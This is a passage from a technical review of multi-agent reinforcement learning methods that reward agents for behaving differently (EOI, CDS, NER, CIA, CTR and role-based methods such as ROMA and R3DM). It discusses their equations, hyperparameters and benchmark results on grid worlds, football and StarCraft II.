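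Jiang and Lu compared EOI and DIAYN in a harder version of the maze, where the team's reward is the smallest number of dots eaten in any of the four rooms, so the team gets nothing until it has eaten dots in all of them. QMIX alone learned slowly. QMIX with EOI found the reward earlier and converged faster than DIAYN with one skill per agent. EOI and DIAYN differ in the form of the bonus, the randomness term and the classifier's regularisers, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these explains EOI's advantage.

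### Getting the bonus to the agent that earned it

The agents share the team reward, but each earns its own bonus. If the algorithm gave every agent the sum of the four bonuses, an agent that stayed with the group would also be rewarded when a teammate left it. Jiang and Lu therefore keep the bonuses separate, in a way that depends on the backbone algorithm.

The bonus is easy to add to MAAC, an actor-critic method in which each agent has its own policy (the actor) and its own critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's updates. Agent i's critic trains on r + α·p(i | o_i), and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

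QMIX is more awkward, because it has only one training target, the team value Q_tot. Jiang and Lu give each agent an extra network, the intrinsic value function, written Q_i^p. Its inputs are the agent's observation and the agent's list of action values, Q_i(o_i), with one number for each action. It learns to predict the total discounted bonus that will follow, by moving towards the target

p(i | o_i) + γ·Q_i^p(o_i′, Q_i(o_i′))

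where o_i′ is the next observation. (Slowly updated copies of the two networks supply the values on the right.)

This network is differentiable, so we can calculate how a small change in each action value would affect the agent's future recognisability. The chain rule then gives the corresponding gradient for the weights of Q_i. Each update combines two gradients, one that makes Q_tot more accurate and one, multiplied by α, that makes the agent more recognisable. If going left would make an agent easier to recognise, the second gradient can raise the value of "left" relative to the other actions. Because α multiplies a gradient here but a reward under MAAC, a value that suits one backbone is little guide to what suits the other.

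Jiang and Lu consider this interference safe because QMIX's individual values have no meaning beyond ranking actions. But the ranking determines what the agent does, so the two gradients can pull its behaviour in opposite directions. Li and colleagues similarly argue that individuality and cooperation are hard to coordinate for long in EOI because each agent pursues both through the same value network. Their method, CDS, gives each agent its own small network alongside the shared one.

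MAAC and QMIX both learn from a buffer of past experience, and the classifier may have changed a great deal since an agent made an observation, so a bonus stored at that time could be out of date. The program therefore stores only the team reward and recomputes the bonus each time it draws a batch. It updates the classifier and the agents in turn, holding one fixed while it updates the other. An exact gradient would also account for how a change in the agents' behaviour changes the classifier, but Jiang and Lu leave that part out because it takes a lot of computation.

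### What happened in the experiments

The first three tasks below are small grid worlds in which each agent had its own network and saw a 5-by-5 block of cells. All three reward the team only at the end of the episode. Battle and football are larger games.

| Task | Learning agents | Steps per episode | Training runs | α with QMIX | α with MAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Men (the four-room maze) | 4 | 30 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
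| Windy Maze | 2 | 15 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Firefighters | 4 | 20 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Battle | 20 | 100 | 5 | 0.02 | – |
| Ten-a-side football | 10 | 100 | 5 | – | 0.04 |

In Pac-Men, the bonus without the two regularisers improved slightly on both backbones. Adding either regulariser alone got agents to go to different rooms and eat more dots, and adding both gave the highest and steadiest reward. With both, the agents' bonus rose sharply before the team reward did, which fits the explanation that agents first became different and then benefited from it.

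In the original QMIX runs, the four agents' random starting weights already made them prefer quite different actions, which gave the classifier differences to learn from. Jiang and Lu also tested four agents that all started with the same weights. The bonus without regularisers then did considerably worse, while the full version did almost as well as before. This is the best evidence that the regularisers solve the problem they were designed for.

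Windy Maze shows the stall in a simpler setting. Two agents start at the bottom of a T-shaped maze with one dot at each end of the crossbar, and neither agent has time to eat both. Past a certain line, a wind pushes an agent to the right 40% of the time, whatever it tries to do, so even random moves often lead to the right-hand dot. MAAC and QMIX averaged a reward of 1 out of a possible 2. The bonus without regularisers hardly helped, because the wind made the two agents' paths so similar. With regularisers, both agents first learned to eat the right-hand dot, and then one switched to the left, where it earned a larger bonus.

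In Firefighters, the agents need to do different jobs as well as go to different places. Four agents start in one of two burning areas and share a tank with four units of water. Spraying a burning cell puts it out and uses one unit, and pumping at a river adds one. The team's reward is the number of fires it has put out. MAAC and QMIX agents sprayed the nearest fires until the tank was empty, for a mean reward of 4. When EOI was added to MAAC, two agents pumped water at the river and the other two fought fires in different areas. No one had specified these jobs in advance. The bonus rewarded agents only for having recognisable views, and agents at the river see different things from agents at a fire.

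EOI also beat three other methods on this task. The first, EDTI, rewards agents for visiting rare states and for influencing their teammates' returns. It got past the reward of 4 but settled below EOI. The second taught each agent a set of skills with DIAYN, then trained a central controller to choose among them. Jiang and Lu suggest it did worse because the agents learned their skills separately and without regard to the task. The third, a role-based method called ROMA, learned more slowly than EOI on QMIX.

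In all three grid worlds, the work can be divided and one agent doesn't have time to do it all, so there is a clear heterogeneity gain (see the previous section). The results show that EOI can find such a gain when the backbone misses it, but not how EOI performs on tasks without one.

The larger games are less tailored to the method. In Battle, 20 agents fight 12 scripted enemies. An agent earns 1 for an attack and 10 for a kill, and loses 2 if it dies. The team's reward is the sum of its agents' rewards. In the football task, ten players face ten scripted defenders, with a reward of 1 for a goal and a penalty of 0.2 for losing the ball. Because there were so many agents, Jiang and Lu switched to a shared network that received each agent's index as an input. EOI still made behaviour more varied and outperformed the baselines in both games.

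They also ran EOI on four maps from SMAC, a benchmark of small StarCraft II battles. On one map, seven Zealots (melee fighters) face 32 Banelings, which explode on contact, so the Zealots must spread out to limit the damage. The standard map was too easy, so Jiang and Lu made the reward sparse, restricted what agents could see and slowed them down. QMIX then rarely found a way to win, while EOI learned one. They also report significant gains on two maps that depend on positioning and on hitting enemies while retreating, but claim none for the fourth, where five marines fight six.

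Other researchers' results have been less favourable to EOI. In Li and colleagues' version of the maze, EOI learned the best strategy more slowly than CDS, and it did worse than CDS in three football scenarios and on four very hard StarCraft maps. On two easier maps, CDS did about as well as its competitors. One was the retreating map, where Jiang and Lu had found a clear benefit from EOI. Li and colleagues suggest that these two maps may require agents to behave alike. They were promoting their own method, so their comparison deserves some of the same suspicion as Jiang and Lu's. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks*, had no method of their own to promote and found EOI less consistent than its backbone.

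### Large weights hurt even where difference helps

Jiang and Lu trained EOI on top of MAAC in Pac-Men with several values of the bonus weight α, and the large values reduced the team's reward. They attribute this to agents concentrating on becoming individuals at the expense of the task, and call the choice of α "a trade-off between success and individuality".

This result is surprising in Pac-Men because the maze is nearly an ideal case for the method: the best strategy is for each agent to take its own room. If the bonus and the task rewarded the same behaviour, a larger weight would do no harm. Both reward agents for taking separate rooms, but they may reward different behaviour inside them. Once an agent has a place to itself, the classifier recognises it whether or not it eats, and an agent alone in a corridor can be as recognisable as one in a room full of food. With a large α, the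 agent has little reason to risk a recognisable position for a few dots. Jiang and Lu don't say what their agents did at high weights, so this is only a plausible account.

In Battle and football, they found that the weight had to be even smaller, because success in these games "is not always aligned with individuality". They cut it from 0.05 to 0.02 with QMIX and from 0.2 to 0.04 with MAAC. Episodes in these games are also several times longer, so a bonus given at every step adds up to more. They also decreased α linearly to zero over training, so that the bonus could help agents separate early on and the final stage optimised only the team reward.

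The decay is a sensible precaution, but it also implies that the bonus is a poor long-term objective in these games. It removes the bias from the reward but doesn't undo what agents have already learned. For example, an agent in a football game may have learned to stay on the far wing because no other agent goes there. Once α reaches zero, the bonus no longer rewards it for staying, but it will only move if it still explores enough to discover that another position is better. If α falls too early, the agents may never learn to behave differently from one another, and if it falls too late, they have less time to drop differences that don't help.

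The published sweep covers one backbone in one small maze, so a designer can't use it to choose a safe value of α for another task. Jiang and Lu suggest that future work could adjust α automatically during training, in whichever direction raises the team reward fastest, but they did not build this.

### When observations reveal too little or too much

EOI depends on observations that reflect what agents have done. Jiang and Lu name two situations in which this fails.

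In the first, every agent sees the full state. All observations at a given moment are then identical, so no classifier can identify which agent made them. Each agent gets α/n per step whatever it does, so the bonus has no effect on behaviour. For tasks where a single observation contains too little information, Jiang and Lu suggest giving the classifier an agent's whole history, as the hidden state of a recurrent network. This could help when agents see the same things now but did different things earlier.

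In the second case, the observation contains the agent's index, and the classifier soon learns to rely on it alone. Every agent then earns close to the full α on every step, again whatever it does. The mutual information between identity and observation is already at its maximum of ln n, so agents can't increase the bonus by behaving differently. This is why Jiang and Lu gave the index to the shared policy network in Battle and football but withheld it from the classifier. This fix is easy to undo by accident, because the hidden state of a recurrent policy that receives the index will probably contain the index too, and a classifier that takes that state as input will have the same problem.

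A robot's model, battery size or fixed starting position may identify it just as well as an index. Fixed starting positions are a particular problem because an agent can stay recognisable by never moving away from its own. A designer can check for such leaks before training by having all the agents follow the same random policy and fitting the classifier to what they see. If the classifier then identifies agents much more often than 1 time in n on fresh episodes, it must be using something other than differences in behaviour.

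## Rewarding agents for distinct trajectories

EOI's classifier uses one observation at a time, so it has trouble telling apart two agents in the same room, even if they arrived by different routes and are about to do different jobs. Li and colleagues' CDS instead rewards differences in whole trajectories. It also uses a penalty to limit how much each agent's own small network can add to the shared one.

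### Splitting a trajectory into steps

CDS tries to maximise the mutual information between an agent's identity and its trajectory τ:

I(τ; id) = E[ln p(τ | id) − ln p(τ)]

To avoid estimating the probability of a whole trajectory at once, CDS splits it into alternating actions and observations. Write h_t for an agent's history up to step t. The chain rule of probability gives

p(τ | id) = p(o_0 | id) · Π_t p(a_t | h_t, id) · p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, id)

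and p(τ) splits the same way with id left out. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the mutual information becomes the expected value of three terms:

- start: ln [p(o_0 | id) / p(o_0)]
- action: Σ_t ln [p(a_t | h_t, id) / p(a_t | h_t)]
- observation: Σ_t ln [p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, id) / p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t)]

The start term depends only on where the environment places the agents, so training can't change it and CDS drops it. The action term measures how much an agent's identity helps predict its next action, given its history. The observation term measures how much identity helps predict what the agent then observes.

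Suppose two agents start at a fork with identical views, and agent 1 always goes left while agent 2 always goes right. At the fork, each agent's action has probability 1 if we know its identity and 1/2 if we don't, so the action term is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. After that, every later term is zero because the history already identifies the agent. The total is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two agents.

### Estimating the action term

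CDS agents usually take the action with the highest value Q and occasionally a random one. These probabilities change only when a different action becomes the best, so they reflect little of the value function. Li and colleagues therefore use a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β₁·Q). The action bonus is the KL divergence between this distribution and p(a | h_t), the action distribution given the same history but not the agent's identity.

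Computing p(a | h_t) exactly requires averaging the agents' policies, weighting each agent by how likely it is to have had the history h_t. CDS instead gives every agent a weight of 1/n. Li and colleagues compared this shortcut with a network that learned the weights, on the StarCraft II map 6h_vs_8z. Equal weights did only slightly better, and their results varied less between runs.

However, the shortcut changes what the bonus measures. After the fork, the correct weights in the left corridor are 1 for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2. With equal weights, the bonus compares agent 1 with what agent 2 *would* do in a corridor it never enters, and it grows on every step where the two would act differently. For four agents, the true mutual information can't exceed 1.386 nats over a whole episode, but the action part of the bonus can reach that much on each step. In the four-room maze, CDS's weights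 would turn that maximum into 0.21 per step, about twice what the team loses on a step when nobody eats.

This bonus also doesn't depend on which action the agent takes, because the divergence is computed over all possible actions. It rewards agents for reaching situations in which they would behave differently from each other.

### Estimating the observation term

For the observation term, CDS trains two networks to predict the next observation. The network q knows the agent's identity and the network q₀ does not. The payment, before scaling, is

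ln q(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, id) − ln q₀(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t)

which is positive when knowing the identity made the prediction better.

Li and colleagues compared predicting the next observation with measuring how much that observation helps to guess the agent's identity, as EOI's classifier does. Predicting the observation worked noticeably better on 6h_vs_8z, even though guessing among n agents is a much simpler problem than predicting a continuous observation. They suspect that using two separately trained predictors has an effect similar to a curiosity bonus, which rewards agents for reaching places they can't yet predict.

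The average bonus equals the true mutual information, minus the error of q, plus the error of q₀, the identity-blind network. Each error is an average KL divergence from the true distribution. Because the error of q₀ raises the bonus, the bonus is no longer a lower bound on the mutual information. An agent can earn it where q₀ predicts badly, even if its teammates behave the same way there.

### What the two scaling factors do

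The complete bonus for one step is the average over agents of

β₂·KL(softmax(β₁·Q(h_t, ·)) ‖ p(· | h_t)) + β₁·ln q(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, id) − ln q₀(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t)

The factor β₂ sets the importance of actions relative to observations. The factor β₁ appears twice. It makes the softmax sharper or flatter, and it also scales the identity-aware prediction. If both predictors are accurate, the observation part averages

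β₁·I(o_{t+1}; id | h_t, a_t) + (1 − β₁)·H(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t)

When β₁ is 1, this is the mutual information. Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.5 in football and on two StarCraft maps. That setting also rewards agents for reaching unpredictable observations, regardless of which agent reaches them. They set it to 2 in the maze and on the other four StarCraft maps, where unpredictable observations reduce the bonus.

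CDS encourages general exploration in some of its experiments and discourages it in others. Li and colleagues say that β₁ adjusts the balance between H(τ) and H(τ | id), and they tuned it separately for the corridor map because each agent faces far more enemies there. A designer who takes CDS's bonus weight β from a published experiment should also take β₁ from that experiment.

### One payment for the whole team

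EOI keeps each agent's bonus separate, but CDS averages the payments and adds the result to the team reward. The training target for the team value is

r + β·r_I + γ·max Q_tot(s′, a′)

where r_I is the bonus above and β is the bonus weight.

Li and colleagues sum the bonus across agents because it inevitably depends on all of them. The action part of the bonus compares each agent with the team average, so when one agent changes its policy, its teammates' bonuses change too. The sum belongs to the team as a whole, and it can be used in QPLEX, the algorithm CDS builds on, without adding any components.

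This works less well when a bonus belongs to one agent. *Toward Efficient Multi-Agent Exploration with Trajectory Entropy Maximization* (Li and Zhu, 2025) gives each agent its own exploration bonus on top of QMIX, so it uses an additional value network to train on these bonuses, much as EOI does.

CDS avoids that extra network, but the mixing network then has to learn from a single number which agents earned the bonus. The same credit-assignment problem helps cause agents to crowd together.

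### A shared value function with private corrections

A bonus for difference is of little use if the network can't represent different policies. CDS gives agent i the value function

Q_i(h, a) = Q_shared(h, a) + Q_i,private(h, a)

The agents share the layers that summarise their histories, the last of which is a recurrent layer with 64 units. Another shared layer computes the shared values, and each agent has its own layer of the same size for its private values. With football's 19 actions, a private layer has only 1,235 parameters. CDS does not give the network each agent's identity as an input, so agents with the same history would choose the same action if all the private values were zero.

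Nothing so far stops the private layers from learning the whole task separately. Li and colleagues therefore add an L1 penalty to the loss, which is λ times the absolute size of the private values. The effect is easiest to see for a single value. If an agent's ideal correction is d and its actual correction is x, minimising

(x − d)² + λ·|x|

gives x = 0 whenever d is between −λ/2 and λ/2, and otherwise moves x towards zero by λ/2. Small differences between agents disappear entirely, and large ones survive almost intact. With λ = 0.1, the value used in football and StarCraft, the cut-off in this simplified case is 0.05. (The cut-off is in units of reward, so a task that pays 100 for a goal needs a different λ from one that pays 1 for a dot.)

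In the four-room maze, the agents used the two parts much as Li and colleagues had hoped. For each location, the researchers divided the variation in the private values across actions by the variation in the shared values. This ratio was considerably higher in the central room and the corridors than in the four outer rooms. The agents apparently relied on their private layers to choose a room and on the shared layer to find dots inside it. The team spread out over the rooms and learned faster than all the baselines.

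### Football and StarCraft

The larger experiments used Google Research Football, a simulator, and SMAC. Li and colleagues ran every method five times on each task.

Li and colleagues chose three attacking scenarios in a football simulator. Two come with the simulator and take place in the opponents' half, and the third is a full-pitch version that they designed. The agents control every player on their side except the goalkeeper, and the team receives a reward of 100 at the end if it scores and −1 if it doesn't. In the half-pitch scenarios, the researchers added a rule that the team loses if the ball or one of its players returns to the team's own half, which cuts out a lot of useless exploration. The rule applied to every method, so the comparison within the study is fair, but the scores aren't comparable with those from the unmodified game.

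In all three scenarios, CDS beat QMIX, QPLEX, EOI and MAVEN, which varies the team's plan from episode to episode rather than making its members differ. In the counter-attack scenario, the trained players moved the ball down the wing, one drew in the defenders and the goalkeeper, and another received a pass across the penalty area and scored.

In StarCraft, CDS came first on the four maps rated super hard in SMAC. On the corridor map, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings and lose if they fight together. The CDS team learned to send one Zealot away to draw off most of the Zerglings. That Zealot died, while the others killed the few Zerglings that remained. Then a second Zealot did the same. A shared policy would struggle to produce this plan, since most of the team has to stay behind when one member leaves.

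CDS showed no clear gain and no visible harm on the two maps classed as merely hard, 5m_vs_6m and 3s_vs_5z. Li and colleagues tuned the bonus weight β for individual maps, setting it to 0.1 on the corridor map but only 0.01 on 5m_vs_6m, where five marines must fight together. The lack of harm on 5m_vs_6m is less reassuring because the bonus was so small.

The tuning also favoured CDS more generally. Li and colleagues searched over 27 combinations of β, β₁ and β₂, using one of the three football scenarios and two of the six StarCraft maps on which they later reported results. They ran the baselines with the original authors' code and settings. Some of CDS's lead may come from this extra tuning.

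### Taking CDS apart

Li and colleagues removed one component at a time and retrained the agents on the football counter-attack and the corridor map.

| Variant | Change | Football counter-attack | Corridor map |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | β = 0 | Noticeably worse than CDS | Worse than CDS |
| No identity term | β₁ = 0 | Noticeably worse | About level with QPLEX |
| No action payment | β₂ = 0 | Smallest drop of the bonus variants | Smallest drop |
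| No observation payment | Both predictors removed | Noticeably worse | Worse than CDS |
| No L1 penalty | λ = 0 | About level with MAVEN | About level with QPLEX |
| Fully shared network | No private layers; identity as an input | Worse than QPLEX | Acceptable |

The observation reward mattered more than the action reward in both tasks. This is a little odd if the bonus works by measuring differences between agents. When two agents have the same history and take the same action, they will often observe the same thing next, so the exact observation term should be small. But β₁ was 0.5 in both tasks, so the observation reward was partly for exploration, and removing it took away that incentive as well.

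The variant without the identity term has a similar complication. Setting β₁ to zero removes the reward for being distinguishable, but also the subtraction that limited the exploration reward. The observation reward doubles where q and q₀ predict equally badly. On the corridor map, this variant and the one without the L1 penalty performed worst, so a team with no bonus did at least as well as one with a bonus that ignored identity. Identity may be what makes the bonus useful, or the bonus may have become too large.

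### Does too much diversity harm cooperation?

Li and colleagues interpret the results without the L1 penalty as evidence that unlimited diversity harms cooperation. That could be right, but removing the penalty lets the bonus make the agents more different and also lets each private layer learn things that the shared layer would otherwise have learned for all of them. Each agent would then have to learn skills such as passing or retreating from its own share of the experience, which would slow learning even without a diversity bonus. The five-a-side football teams that Bettini and colleagues trained with separate networks and no diversity bonus had this problem.

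Testing a team with neither the penalty nor the bonus would have separated the two explanations. If it had done as badly as the team that lacked only the penalty, the damage would have come from the loss of sharing, whereas a much better result would have meant that the unrestrained bonus caused it. Measuring how differently the agents behaved in each variant would also have helped, since the results don't show that the team without the penalty was the most diverse.

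The "harm" is also relative to CDS. On the corridor map, the team without the penalty lost the benefit of CDS and performed about as well as QPLEX, the backbone, which has no bonus.

The fully shared variant is a more direct test of the bonus. It has no private layers and no penalty, and it receives the agent's identity as an input, as Li and colleagues' QPLEX baseline does. It is therefore close to plain QPLEX with the diversity bonus added, and in football it did worse than plain QPLEX. Li and colleagues conclude that agents can hardly become different without the special architecture. That would explain why the bonus didn't help, but not why the team earned less than it would have without the bonus, which is what crowding out means.

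Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) later tested the same variant, under the name SCDS, as a simple comparison for methods that share one network. In *Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition*, they ran it five times on each of six StarCraft maps. The table shows the average percentage of battles won near the end of training.

| Map | QMIX | QPLEX | CDS bonus with a fully shared network |
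|---|---|---|---|
| 10m_vs_11m | 89 | 80 | 73 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 91 | 83 | 58 |
| 7sz | 33 | 49 | 15 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 36 | 13 | 0 |
| corridor | 58 | 38 | 52 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 38 | 16 | 0 |

The version with the bonus did worse than QPLEX on every map except corridor, where Li and colleagues had also found its results acceptable. Some of the gaps are within the variation between runs, but the gap on 7sz is larger than that variation, since the standard deviations there were 4 and 8 points.

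Li, Zhu and colleagues found much the same in *Learning Distinguishable Trajectory Representation with Contrastive Loss* (2024). Their fully shared version of CDS scored below QMIX on seven of ten tasks. In a version of the four-room maze, it scored 0.37 to QMIX's 0.21, which fits the idea that a maze with separate rooms suits this kind of bonus unusually well.

Both groups were introducing rival methods, so they had no reason to make CDS look good. They may also have used bonus weights that were too large for some of these maps, since Li and colleagues had needed values from 0.01 to 0.1. Even so, their results agree with CDS's own football ablation. Together, the three studies suggest that most of CDS's success depends on combining the bonus with private layers and a penalty, and that adding only the bonus to an existing shared network is a considerable risk.

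### Agents that return to familiar places

CDS can also fail in a task that clearly rewards agents for separating. Four of its six authors reported such a case two years later in *Never Explore Repeatedly in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Two agents start in the middle of a 6-by-12-cell maze and have 50 steps. The team gets 100 if the agents stand in two different corners at the same moment, and nothing otherwise. Each agent can see its own position and its teammate's.

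The CDS agents never succeeded. They mostly wandered near the start, as did the MAVEN agents. To see why, the researchers recorded which combinations of positions the agents visited and compared the records every 100,000 steps. The CDS agents visited a clearly different set at 700,000 steps, but then returned to their earlier behavior.

This happens because the predictors are trained on the agents' recent behavior and forget areas the agents have left. As their predictions there get worse, the bonus becomes erratic and can rise again, which draws the agents back. In this maze, with β₁ at 0.5, a place that both predictors have forgotten earns the same bonus as a place no agent has ever visited.

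The proposed remedy, NER, multiplies the bonus by a number that depends on how familiar the situation is. The program saves the agents' joint observation every ten episodes and never deletes any. At each step, it compares the current joint observation o with ten saved ones and computes

scale = 1 / (√(Σ ε/(d² + ε)) + ε)

where d is the distance to a saved observation and ε is 0.001. If all ten are identical to o, the scale is about 0.32. If all ten are at a distance of 1, it is about 9.9, so the bonus is 31 times larger. The calculation involves no neural network, so it has nothing to forget.

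NER was the only method tested that earned the reward of 100 in the maze. It also beat CDS on three small StarCraft maps that gave rewards only at the end. But in one football scenario, it learned quickly, then got much worse for a while before recovering. The players could score equally well by passing to either side, and the bonus kept leading them to try the alternatives. Each of the football and StarCraft results comes from three training runs.

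Li, Zhu and colleagues make a more theoretical criticism of identity bonuses. They consider the logarithmic bonus, ln q(i | τ) + ln n, which equals ln n for a familiar trajectory that the classifier recognises with certainty. They assume that q(i | τ) is zero for an unfamiliar trajectory, so the bonus is minus infinity and the agents keep to familiar trajectories.

The infinite penalty comes from that assumption. If the classifier guessed at chance instead, the bonus would be zero, leaving only a milder preference for familiar trajectories. But the argument doesn't describe CDS very well, because CDS predicts observations instead of identities. In new places, q and q₀ will both predict badly. If they are equally bad, the observation bonus is positive when β₁ is below 1 and negative when it is above 1. Whether CDS discourages agents from going to new places therefore depends on how the designer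 sets β₁.

### Using identity to assign credit

Liu and colleagues agree that agents in a team should often behave differently, but they attribute the lack of diversity to the mixing network. If the network does not distinguish between agents when it assigns credit for the reward, the agents will learn similar behavior, whatever bonus they receive.

They define the credit of agent k at step t as

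x_t^k = ∂Q_tot / ∂Q_k

which is how much the team value would change if agent k's value rose slightly. To test whether QMIX uses identity when it assigns credit, they shuffled the order of the agents' values before each round of training, so that the mixing network could not know which value came from which agent. On two StarCraft maps, the shuffled version won about as often as ordinary QMIX, and the two assigned similar credits. QMIX evidently made little use of identity there. This alone doesn't show that it ought to have done, since the maps might not require it.

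Their method, CIA, makes the credits identifiable. It collects an agent's credits over an episode of N steps into a list x^k, and it learns a matching list of N numbers, w^k, for each of the K agents. The similarity between a pair of lists is their dot product. The added loss is

L = −E[ln (exp(x^k · w^k) / Σ_j exp(x^j · w^k))]

which is low when w^k matches the credits of agent k much better than those of its teammates. This contrastive loss, known as InfoNCE, gives another lower bound on mutual information:

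I(x; w) ≥ ln K − L

If two agents always get the same credits, L is ln 2 and the bound is zero. If each list matches only its own agent, L approaches zero and the bound approaches ln 2.

CIA adds α·L to the ordinary training loss. The agents receive no extra reward, and the added term acts directly on the mixing network. CIA can't work with every backbone, though. VDN adds up the agents' values, so every agent's credit is always 1 and the added term can't change it.

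In a small game called Turn, two agents take turns eating apples of their own colour, each waiting trapped behind a fence during the other's turn. The team gets a reward of 10 for each apple and loses 1 if the trapped agent tries to move. Under CIA, each agent's credit rose and fell with its turns, but QMIX sometimes gave more credit to the trapped agent.

On the six StarCraft maps, Liu and colleagues chose α from eight candidate values, separately for each map and backbone. The changes below are in percentage points.

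| Map | Change to QMIX | α | Change to QPLEX | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10m_vs_11m | +6 | 0.02 | +2 | 0.1 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | +4 | 0.02 | +5 | 0.02 |
| 7sz | −4 | 0.005 | +9 | 0.02 |
| 6h_vs_8z | +13 | 0.005 | +50 | 0.1 |
| corridor | +22 | 0.02 | −11 | 0.02 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | +49 | 0.1 | +39 | 0.04 |

The two falls are small compared with the variation between runs. The largest gain for QMIX is more convincing. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, CIA raised its win rate from 38% to 87% and made it much more reliable, reducing the standard deviation from 34 points to 4.

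It is less certain that diversity was the reason. Liu and colleagues show examples of their agents encircling enemies and taking turns to attack, but they did not measure how differently the agents behaved. The loss only requires the credits to be distinguishable. In principle, the mixing network could do this by giving one agent slightly more credit throughout every episode, without changing how the agents behave.

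### Separating trajectories inside the network

Li, Zhu and colleagues' method, CTR, applies a similar contrastive loss to the agents' own network. The network turns an agent's history into a list of numbers, its *trajectory representation*, from which a final layer computes the action values. CTR learns an identity vector for each agent and trains the network to keep an agent's representation close to its own identity vector and far from its teammates' identity vectors. Its loss compares the correct pairs with all n(n − 1) wrong ones (12 for a team of four), whereas the ordinary InfoNCE loss compares one correct pair with n − 1 wrong ones.

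Like CIA, CTR adds a loss term and doesn't change the reward, so an agent can't earn reward by moving to a spot where a classifier will recognise it. CTR also gives the network no identity input, so agents with identical histories still have identical representations, and the loss can only amplify differences that already exist. The final layer can discard those differences, so agents with very different representations can still take the same action when the task requires it.

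To check this last point, Li, Zhu and colleagues tested CTR on four StarCraft maps where marines do best by all firing at the same enemy. CTR scored between 0.91 and 0.95, and QMIX scored between 0.43 and 0.87. These results show that CTR allows agents to act alike, but they probably exaggerate its advantage over QMIX. On 10m_vs_11m, Li, Zhu and colleagues' QMIX scored 0.43, but Liu and colleagues' QMIX won 89% of its battles on the same map and version of StarCraft II, nearly matching CTR's 0.91.

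CTR had more room for a real gain on harder tasks. It raised QMIX's score from 0.57 to 0.82 on the corridor map and from 0.36 to 0.85 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. It also helped in SMACv2, a newer version of the benchmark with random starting positions and teams, where agents can't win by memorising a sequence of moves. Scores in its three scenarios rose from 0.41–0.68 to 0.73–0.83. In heat maps of one scenario, CTR agents moved over the whole battlefield, while agents trained with EOI or the fully shared version of CDS stayed in limited areas.

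The ablations suggest that the form of the loss matters. When Li, Zhu and colleagues replaced the learned identity vectors with fixed ones, CTR did no better than QMIX, and the agents' representations were mixed together. An ordinary classification loss, which only trains the network to identify the agent, also did worse than the contrastive one. Liu and colleagues had found the same for credits on the two hardest maps in that comparison.

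Mutual information stops rising once a classifier can identify every agent with certainty, however much further apart the agents move. In *Encouraging metric-aware diversity in contrastive representation space*, Li and Zhu (2025), who had both worked on CTR, instead maximise the Wasserstein distance between the agents' trajectory distributions, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to turn into another. This distance keeps growing as the agents separate, so it can distinguish a team whose agents differ slightly from one whose agents differ a lot. It also has no built-in point at which the agents count as different enough.

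## Tying behaviour to roles instead of fixed identities

EOI and CDS reward an agent for behaviour that reveals its index. Agent 3 earns the bonus by consistently acting in ways that identify it as agent 3, even in tasks where any agent could do the job. Many tasks also require agents to swap jobs partway through. In a StarCraft II battle, the healthiest marine might stand at the front to draw fire, then need to swap places a few seconds later when a different marine is the healthiest.

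An identity bonus discourages such swaps. Suppose two agents guard separate rooms, and EOI's classifier assigns probability 0.9 to each agent's correct identity. If they swap rooms, each agent's bonus drops from 0.9α to 0.1α per step until the classifier learns the new assignment. If they keep swapping so that each spends half its time in each room, the mutual information between identity and room falls to zero, as it did when the rooms were assigned by coin toss. CDS uses whole trajectories, which helps only if the agents swap in a predictable order, for example if agent 1 always starts on the left.

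Role-based methods instead make behaviour depend on a *role*, a learned variable that describes the part an agent is currently playing. An agent's role can change during an episode, and several agents can share one.

### ROMA's learned roles

*ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) was the first to learn such roles with deep reinforcement learning. At each step, a network uses an agent's current observation to produce a normal distribution, then samples the agent's role from it as three numbers. A *hypernetwork* (a network that outputs the weights of another network) then uses the role to generate the agent's own value network. Agents with similar roles therefore have similar networks and learn from each other's experience.

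Two extra loss terms shape the roles without changing the agents' reward. One is meant to make roles *identifiable* by raising the mutual information between an agent's role and its past trajectory, given its current observation. The other makes them *specialised*. For every pair of agents, either one agent's role should be predictable from the other's trajectory, or their trajectories should score as dissimilar on a learned measure. Two agents can therefore satisfy this term by sharing a role. A penalty on high dissimilarity scores stops the network from scoring every pair as different.

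The mutual information in ROMA's identifiability term is always zero, because ROMA draws the role from the current observation alone. Once that observation is known, the past trajectory adds no information about the role. The loss may still stabilise the roles by pulling them towards what a network can predict from the agent's history. This fits the ablations, in which the identifiability term alone helped only slightly and the specialisation term mattered more.

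Wang and colleagues ran each method five times per StarCraft map, and ROMA substantially outperformed QMIX and MAVEN. On 10m_vs_11m, the Marines' roles first depended on their positions as they formed an arc, and later on their health as the healthiest moved forward and the injured moved back. On MMM2, one healer, two Marauders and seven Marines face a stronger team. ROMA's dissimilarity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.96 for trajectories of different unit types and 0.08 for those of the same type. Without the two loss terms, ROMA never won a battle on MMM2.

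### R3DM's reward for different futures

*SMAUG* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) adds a reward for trajectories that reveal an agent's current subtask. *R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025) goes further and rewards roles for leading to different future behaviour. In the paper's example, two drones have to put out two fires. If they have seen much the same things so far, a method that infers roles from the past will give them similar roles, and both may fly to the same fire.

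R3DM learns its roles the same way as an earlier method, ACORM. A recurrent network summarises each agent's history as 128 numbers, and another network turns this summary into a role of 64 numbers. Periodically, k-means sorts the summaries into a fixed number of clusters, usually three. A contrastive loss then pulls each agent's role towards the roles of agents in the same cluster and pushes it away from those in other clusters.

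The reward comes from the mutual information between the role z and the agent's next k steps, given its history h_t. The chain rule splits it much as it did for CDS, with the role in place of the identity:

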